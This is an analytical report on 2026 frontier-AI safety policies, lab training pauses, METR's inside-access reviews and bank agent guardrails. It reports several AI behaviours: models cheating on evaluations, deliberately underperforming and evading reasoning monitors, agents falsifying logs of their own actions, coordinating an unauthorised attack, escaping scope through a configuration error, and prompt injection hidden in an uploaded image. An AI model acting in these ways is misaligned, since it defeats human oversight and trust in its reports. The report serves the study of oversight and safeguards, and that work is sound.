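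Anthropic dropped or weakened several specific commitments along with the pause pledge. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic had also promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and a "strong argument" for safety at that point is also only a recommendation. Outside reviewers have since disputed how this threshold was applied. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations without making them a formal category, but it removed its references to them months before hacking by AI agents became the industry's most visible safety failure.

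In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. Its Risk Reports cover released models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. If a report covers a model above the research threshold and the published version omits information readers need to judge the risk, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic also promised that a third party would check about once a year whether it had followed its own procedures.

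Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that the company describes as public targets, not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its filters for biological and chemical weapons. The method had to match or outperform all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such jailbreaks. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports meeting this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can lead to real work, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

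Version 3.0 still contains two situations in which Anthropic would "delay AI development and deployment as needed". In the first, Anthropic has a model above the research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for safety, and Anthropic falls short of their standard. Both conditions would be hard to meet. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead will be rare, and the second commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model can't make a convincing case for safety.

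### Moved goalposts

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a question of trust. Anthropic had said it wouldn't go ahead if that would be dangerous, and it withdrew that commitment after judging that competition had made it unwise. Such a promise is supposed to hold even when keeping it becomes difficult. If the company can withdraw it then, outsiders learn little from any replacement.

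Williams and Freund at first reacted similarly but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it but use the footnote to carry on anyway, or drop it openly. They preferred dropping it openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they also thought that a company that actually stopped would send a credible signal that the danger was serious, and could prompt governments to deal with the collective problem. A company that instead called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified releasing the model wouldn't have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reporting.

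The argument about competition is strongest for a long pause, in which a careful developer might lose its place among the leaders, and weaker for a delay of a few weeks. It also doesn't explain every change in version 3.0, since Anthropic could have kept more promises that would have had little effect on its competitive position. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals, and board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level.

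With version 3.0, outsiders lost a way to show that Anthropic was due to pause. Under version 2.2, a critic could point to a threshold, argue that the model had crossed it and ask why the company hadn't stopped. Critics can still dispute Anthropic's reasoning, but they will seldom be able to show that the company has broken a promise to stop.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's second framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

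On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Further tests removed much of the doubt. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-defended operating system. While working on 20 recently disclosed flaws that OpenAI had given it to exploit, Astra discovered and used two others that nobody had reported.

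On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It began the rollout two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, so the limits on access applied mainly to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI first offered to a small group of testers.

At this level, the framework required OpenAI to specify safeguards and security standards for a Critical model, and to halt development until it had done so. OpenAI also had to reduce the risk sufficiently during development as well as before release, and to judge that the remaining risk of severe harm was small enough for the planned release.

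Whether OpenAI halted development when it should have depends on when the duty to halt began. After 7 August, it stopped the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls and continued the work that did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that a "significant number" of tasks were still paused on 18 August. If the duty began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, development should have stopped completely until the standards existed. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had written its new requirements by then. The framework's instruction to halt doesn't make clear which starting point applies. The framework also calls for additional safeguards on models merely "forecasted to reach" Critical, but those safeguards can fall short of a complete halt.

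The framework was also out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described that update as future work, and two weeks later it judged Astra against the existing threshold. OpenAI didn't break a commitment, because it had only said that it expected to make the update. But it had to write the standard for its most dangerous level in the same weeks that it was preparing a finished model for sale. Campos and colleagues hoped early planning would avoid this commercial pressure.

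OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This per-request rate overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying. However, anyone who gets past the model's refusals still has to get past separate filters and account monitoring. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach and left tempting targets around the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

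However, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating details there. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to hide, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. One of OpenAI's safeguards for the release was monitoring that reads this reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but less reassuring given that Astra is better at avoiding flags. OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it had instructed the model to evade, and it disclosed on the day of release that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

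The release therefore complied with the framework based on OpenAI's own judgement that the risk was small enough. Outsiders had no stated number to check that judgement against. The Safety Advisory Group makes the assessment, and the company's leaders can overrule it.

A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it released a coding model in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied the allegation. A finding against the company could have led to fines under the California law.

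### The pauses in training

OpenAI first paused training after the Hugging Face breach. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its controls. It kept its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical. The new controls required extra computing power, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to what the monitored models used.

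Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A few days earlier, Anthropic had concluded in a 186-page report that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Yet on 31 August Anthropic announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

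OpenAI paused work again in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time, it halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The system works at the level of the computing service, so research teams don't have to build a separate shutdown method for each experiment.

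Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Only weeks before, OpenAI had presented staying within such limits as one of Astra's main improvements. Evidently, a developer can't assume that the next version of a model will keep the good behaviour of the last one. On 18 November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

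### Steps required and steps chosen

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". The table below applies his distinction to the companies' decisions in 2026. The last column compares each decision with the company's written framework, though the companies might classify some decisions differently.

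| Step | When | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August | Yes, because Critical models need extra safeguards during development |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Mostly no, since it was largely a response to the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI held back its largest training run | Until 28 August | Partly, because the run was for future versions of Astra, but OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting |
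| Anthropic suspended riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | No |
| OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, after 20 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Probably, if its safeguards were insufficient, but OpenAI made that judgement |
| Anthropic postponed training its next model | November to January | No |

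Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first of these as required by the framework. This is the clearest case of a written threshold changing what a company did. Most of the longer stoppages happened because managers chose to stop after something had gone wrong. That reflects well on the managers, who accepted the costs of stopping when their rules didn't clearly require it. But different managers, or the same ones under more pressure, could have decided not to stop without breaking any written promise.

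The pauses are also relevant to the claim that a developer would fall behind if it stopped alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the same summer without a binding agreement between them, and both remained among the leading developers. But every pause with a known length lasted weeks, so they don't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

### Anthropic's November delay

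On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which didn't follow an incident. The company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research later ones, to limit how far AI systems can improve their successors without human involvement.

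Amodei wrote that no security problem had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standard it must meet before training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow by about 27% in six weeks.

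Investors seemed unworried by the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose on the news. She also noted that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been among the company's closest allies. One day's share price doesn't show how investors would react to a pause of unknown length, but the rise is evidence against the idea that any delay lowers a company's share price.

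Amodei hasn't committed to resuming in January and could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic would again make that decision itself. Amodei has proposed a law that would limit companies' control over such decisions. It would require them to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and let regulators block either step if the danger is unacceptable.

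## What have reviewers with inside access found?

Outsiders usually have to judge a developer by what it chooses to publish. In 2026 a few reviewers had more access, including to unreleased models, internal test scores and the people who run the experiments. METR, which did much of this work, looked mainly at AI agents used inside the companies that build them. It examined whether the agents could escape supervision and whether they are speeding up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up.

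### Agents at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, reports on a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside a company would act against its intentions. The report covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies provided access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models.

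METR studied the capabilities and alignment of agents inside AI companies, and the companies' monitoring of them. These affect whether an agent could escape its developer's control, whether it would try, and whether anyone would notice. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge.

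"Plausibly" could mean a 5% chance to one reader and 50% to another. A company with a numerical risk tolerance, as Campos and colleagues recommend, couldn't tell from that word whether it had exceeded the tolerance. METR could fairly answer that nobody has the data for a trustworthy number. METR's judgement is still useful as a warning about which safeguards to check, but it isn't precise enough to determine whether the risk is acceptable.

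Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company took days to realise it. OpenAI had started those runs itself as part of a test, so the case only partly fits METR's description. But the agents got around their restrictions and coordinated an attack that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, so METR's conclusion in May doesn't look alarmist.

### A measurement that broke down

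In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave METR the model, its unedited written reasoning and updated answers to questions from the Frontier Risk Report. METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, a metric based on task length that METR usually uses.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR's measurement to work. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

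The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. When a model cheats, evaluators can't tell whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underrate a capable model that happened to find a shortcut, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it never showed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

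Although the independent measurement failed, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it is based partly on the developer's own figures.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of this. It reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments and its decision not to train models on their written reasoning in a way that might teach them to disguise it.

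The Hugging Face breach weakens this reassurance. OpenAI had run the hacking tests without reasoning monitors, and its staff let the tests continue despite early warnings. A reviewer who learns about incidents from the company will hear only about those the company has recognised. METR's evidence about the model held up better. In some of the incidents OpenAI had shared, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and in July agents running on the same model worked together on a much larger scale.

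METR also warned that a better-behaved successor might be more worrying, since it could have learned to evade detection. It pointed out that an ordinary pre-release test can't show whether a model has improved or learned to hide, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems. The question later arose with Astra, which had fewer flags for misbehaviour but more control over its written reasoning.

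### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

METR was unconvinced by the section on recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In recursive self-improvement, each AI model speeds up the development of the next, so dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

In its review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section relied heavily on private evidence, some of which METR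 had seen through other work with the company.

METR then spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, on a much closer review of Anthropic's internal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could use, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of the code written across the company and in some research teams, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR would have found relevant.

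METR published its assessment on 5 November. Its main figure comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That estimate includes models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier put the factor at about 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku model, and Mowshowitz attributes the rise to 1.9 to the newer internal models. An outsider who tracked only released models would have seen less of the acceleration.

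METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old rate, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Overall, METR is less certain than the statistical interval implies. It wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one, because benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

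Using the same scores, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a factor of about 1.4 after allowing for a one-off jump in ability. Bigger training runs usually bring such a jump, and Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger run. His estimate is below METR's statistical interval but within its looser range.

If Mythos was a one-off, its successors should have returned to the old rate of improvement. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, but the earliest of them is weak evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report* says Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The case against Ord's reading therefore depends mostly on Models 3 and 4.

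Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. If it was catching up, some of the acceleration should fade once it has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced him.

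The finding applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR cautioned that messier work may not have sped up as much, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR observed that AI's scores in mathematics hadn't accelerated much, even as models helped to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

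Even a 1.4-fold speedup in progress would strain Anthropic's safety schedule. At twice the old pace, as much progress would happen in the three to six months between its Risk Reports as used to happen in six to twelve months.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has exactly doubled, and 80% of the increase is simply attributed to AI, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

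METR reached this figure partly by elimination. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But it doubts that these causes can explain why the faster pace has lasted.

The timing also fits, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a model that suddenly codes better will raise the benchmark scores whether or not it then helps anyone build its successor. Whether the pace stayed high afterwards is stronger evidence, but only about a year of data exists.

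In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR finds such self-reports hard to interpret, consistent with its criticism of the survey in the February report.

Even if AI did make people 12 times as productive, research wouldn't progress 12 times as fast. In a hypothetical project where half the time goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments to run, making the people 12 times as fast would cut the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54 of the original. The project would finish about 1.8 times as fast, and nearly all the remaining time would be spent waiting.

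Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used public data to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, then applied standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption about the code is questionable because agents may write more lines than a person would to do the same job.

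METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms. It found no significant bottleneck. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident that it found everything.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what two years would have brought at a baseline rate.

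To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will likely lead to even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this doubling from a doubling of researchers' productivity, so Kwa's estimate wouldn't be enough to meet the threshold even if everyone accepted it.

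In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed that section with access to the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic's phrase was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a factor of 1.1, which most readers would find much less alarming.

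METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

No measurement of this kind could show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of 2 in July. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 0.03, while the interval around METR's later estimate of 1.9 is 1.3 wide. The choice of baseline, meaning the fastest sustained progress without AI's help, can also determine whether the factor reaches 2. If a capability index now rises by 19.7 points a year, the factor is 1.97 against a baseline of 10 points a year, 2.01 against 9.8, and 1.64 against 12. Anthropic also decides what counts as "substantial" or "likely".

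A company could reduce this problem by treating the threshold as a range. For example, it could start preparing its safeguards when the top of the interval reached two, without waiting for the central estimate to reach it. Stelling and colleagues look for this kind of safety margin.

Anthropic soon went further than its August position. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the pace of the company's progress and where it stood under its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Five days later, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It was still evaluating the implications and said further reports would follow.

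Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new Mythos 5.2 model, dated a day before the filing, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two documents are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes. Acting on expectation is more cautious, since a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing of 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in time.

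However, a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic didn't specify in the investor filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages at the time, so anyone following Anthropic's safety commitments had to find the news in the filing.

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI-development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The policy also calls for ambitious security research and systematic checks of models' alignment. It isn't clear whether Anthropic must yet show outside reviewers a nearly complete Risk Report. That duty depends on a model being above the threshold, and Anthropic has declared the threshold met without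 naming such a model.

### Checking a redacted report

METR's full assessment of Anthropic runs to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR stated that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except those it noted.

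McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive. McCandlish added that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR had warned about.

The second reason is persuasive for technical details. If METR had described which research methods benefit most from AI, competitors could have copied them. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, so an outsider can't tell which reason explains any particular redaction.

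What remains public varies a good deal from one finding to another.

| Finding | What readers can examine | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress is 1.9 times as fast | Index scores, including some for internal models, and partial checks with public data | Evidence that made METR take the estimate more seriously |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | The timing and some staff accounts | Most of the reasoning behind the figure |
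| No significant bottleneck is in sight | METR's conclusion and its stated doubts | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| Acceleration had reached 1.97 by the August report's own figures | METR's result and Anthropic's public wording | The figures METR used |
| Anthropic has met its threshold | The statement in the prospectus | Forecasts for future models |

Ord challenged the benchmark finding, which is the easiest to dispute. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted. If he is right, critics can publicly dispute only the weaker evidence, because they can't see the stronger evidence.

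METR's conclusions have nonetheless changed the minds of some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers of the Hugging Face breach, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong. His reaction shows how much he trusts METR's judgement, but it doesn't independently confirm the redacted findings.

A second group with the same access could test METR's interpretation without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz favours a more forceful method, the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full report, including the analysis of bottlenecks that the public version leaves out.

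## What can third-party tools do that platform controls cannot?

A reviewer with METR's access can learn a great deal about a developer's unreleased models, but not which fees a particular bank refunds, or to whom. Many mistakes that would hurt the bank and its customers depend on such facts. The developer doesn't have these facts, so someone else has to set up the controls that need them. That could be the bank, a vendor it hires, or a cloud provider whose tools the bank configures with its own rules.

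### One request, from login to reply

Suppose a customer logs in to the bank's website and asks the agent to refund a $40 late fee. She attaches a PDF receipt to show that she paid on time.

The bank's login system first checks who she is and issues a signed token, a short digital record of her identity that the agent can pass on but can't alter. Only the bank can do this, because it holds its customers' login details. The developer receives the request under the bank's account and doesn't learn which customer made it unless the bank shares that.

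A filter then screens the message and the receipt for attacks and sensitive data. The bank can build this filter, buy it from a vendor or rent it from a cloud provider. The filter usually receives little besides the text, and sometimes not all of the text. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, its filter reads PDFs but doesn't screen images embedded in files or decode encoded text. A fraudster could therefore hide instructions in an image embedded in the receipt.

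The request next reaches the model, which may refuse it because of its training. For a commercial model, only the developer controls that training. The model has more context than most filters, since it receives the conversation, the bank's written instructions and any records the agent has fetched. But it receives all of this as text, and can mistake a sentence in a receipt for an instruction. For this reason, the Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

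The developer or cloud provider also runs classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. Classifiers are programs trained to sort text into categories such as violence or attempted attack. These categories are general, so none of them covers a polite request for $40.

To grant the refund, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the refund system, the account and the amount. Other software has to carry out the call, so the bank can put a permission gateway between the model and that software. The gateway checks the call against the customer's token and the bank's rules. For instance, the rules might require that the account in the call match the one in the token and that the amount be under $50. A vendor or cloud provider can supply the gateway, but the bank has to set the rules.

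Another filter checks the agent's reply before the customer reads it, and might remove someone else's account number. The bank, its vendor and the platform can each run a filter like this.

Each system involved keeps its own log. The developer can record the model's inputs and outputs, but only the bank can connect those records with the login and the refund. The bank should store its log where the agent can't write to it, because reviewers of the Hugging Face breach found that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions.

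Finally, a request that the rules don't settle goes to a person. That person needs authority to spend the bank's money, which neither the developer nor the vendor has. AWS warns of "approval fatigue" when a company relies on people as its main control. An employee who approves several hundred refunds a day will soon stop reading the requests.

### Who knows what

*AI security beyond the model*, a white paper from NSS Labs, which tests security products, argues that the most consequential weaknesses often lie outside the model, in the data, tools and permissions that a company connects to it. NSS Labs wrote the paper with F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell security products, but readers can accept the division of knowledge it describes without trusting these companies.

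| Information or power | Developer or cloud provider | Bank and its vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks across many customers | Can compare traffic from all the customers it serves | The bank has only its own traffic, though a vendor may serve other banks |
| Changing how the model behaves | The developer can retrain it | Only if the bank can adjust the model's weights |
| Which customer is logged in, and what she may see | Only if the bank passes it on | Yes |
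| How sensitive a record is | Can recognise common types, such as card numbers | Yes, including the bank's own classifications |
| Business rules, such as refund limits | Only those the bank supplies | Yes |
| State of connected systems, such as an earlier refund | Only what the tools return to the model | Yes |

The first two rows describe a considerable advantage for the developer. If someone tries the same trick on fifty companies, each company might see only one odd customer, but the developer could notice the pattern, close the account behind it and train the next model to resist the trick.

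The other rows matter when an ordinary action is wrong at this bank. Suppose the bank has reported a customer's account to the authorities for suspected money laundering. In many countries, the bank isn't allowed to tell her. The agent looks up the account, finds the flag, and tells her it can't refund the fee while the account is under investigation. The bank may have just broken the law, even though people normally want a model to be this candid and a general filter would detect no threat, attack or card number in the reply.

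The bank could write a filter for this sort of reply, but it would be safer to keep the flag out of the data the agent can read and have the refund system reject the request without giving a reason. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that would help, because it can remove sensitive data from a tool's answer before the agent receives it. The bank would need to take the same care with explanations for refusals, since some monitors send their reasoning back to the agent so that it can try something else, and the agent might repeat that reasoning to the customer.

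A vendor gets this knowledge only if the bank connects the vendor's tool to the bank's identity system and records. Being separate from the developer isn't enough. If the bank sends the tool only the text of each message, the tool has less context than the model it is supposed to check.

### Three ways to build a guardrail

Many runtime guardrails use a trained classifier to estimate how likely a text is to break a policy. The customer sets how high that likelihood must be before the guardrail blocks the text. Google Cloud offers three sensitivity levels and doesn't recommend the highest for general content because it would block too many harmless messages.

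Even an accurate classifier can enforce the wrong policy. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a customer-service user accidentally types a credit card number and the filter blocks the message. But a bank customer reporting a stolen card may have good reason to type its number. The bank would want the tool to mask the number before the model reads it, or to let the message through to a system that can freeze the card.

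A rule engine looks for exact words or patterns. It is fast, and the people who write its rules can predict what it will do, but it catches only the forms they thought of. A rule that blocks nine-digit social security numbers will miss one that the model has spelled out in words. NSS Labs asks how many ways an AI system could disguise such a number.

The remaining method uses a second language model as a judge. The bank writes its policy in ordinary English, and the judge checks whether each message complies. A judge can distinguish a news report about violence from a threat, which a list of banned words can't do.

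Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes one such product. Its judge receives the text of a single message, either the user's latest or the model's reply. It doesn't receive the bank's instructions to the agent, the earlier conversation, any attachments or the tool calls. Databricks acknowledges that the judge therefore can't detect an attack that builds up over several messages. A bank also couldn't rely on the judge to enforce a policy such as "block a second refund request", because the judge would receive the second request without the first.

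### Permission gateways

A gateway is better suited to refunds because it checks what the agent is about to do, whatever the conversation was about. Amazon's version has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It blocks every tool call by default, and the bank writes rules that permit particular ones. If the rules would always forbid a tool, the gateway leaves it off the list it sends the agent, so the model isn't told the tool exists.

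AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the rules can refer to the user's identity and the details of the call, and that the gateway logs each decision. The customer's identity is more trustworthy than the refund amount, because the identity comes from a signed token and the amount comes from the model. The gateway can keep that amount below $50, but it can't tell whether the customer really paid on time, because the evidence is a PDF she uploaded.

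Staff can write the rules in English, and a language model translates them into a formal language called Cedar. Software then checks the result mathematically. In one of AWS's examples, one rule allows gold customers refunds of less than $100, while another forbids them refunds of less than $500. Because a prohibition always overrides a permission, gold customers would get no refunds. The software catches mistakes like this, which people easily overlook when the rules are pages apart. But it can't catch a limit of $500 that someone meant to set at $50, because that rule is logical.

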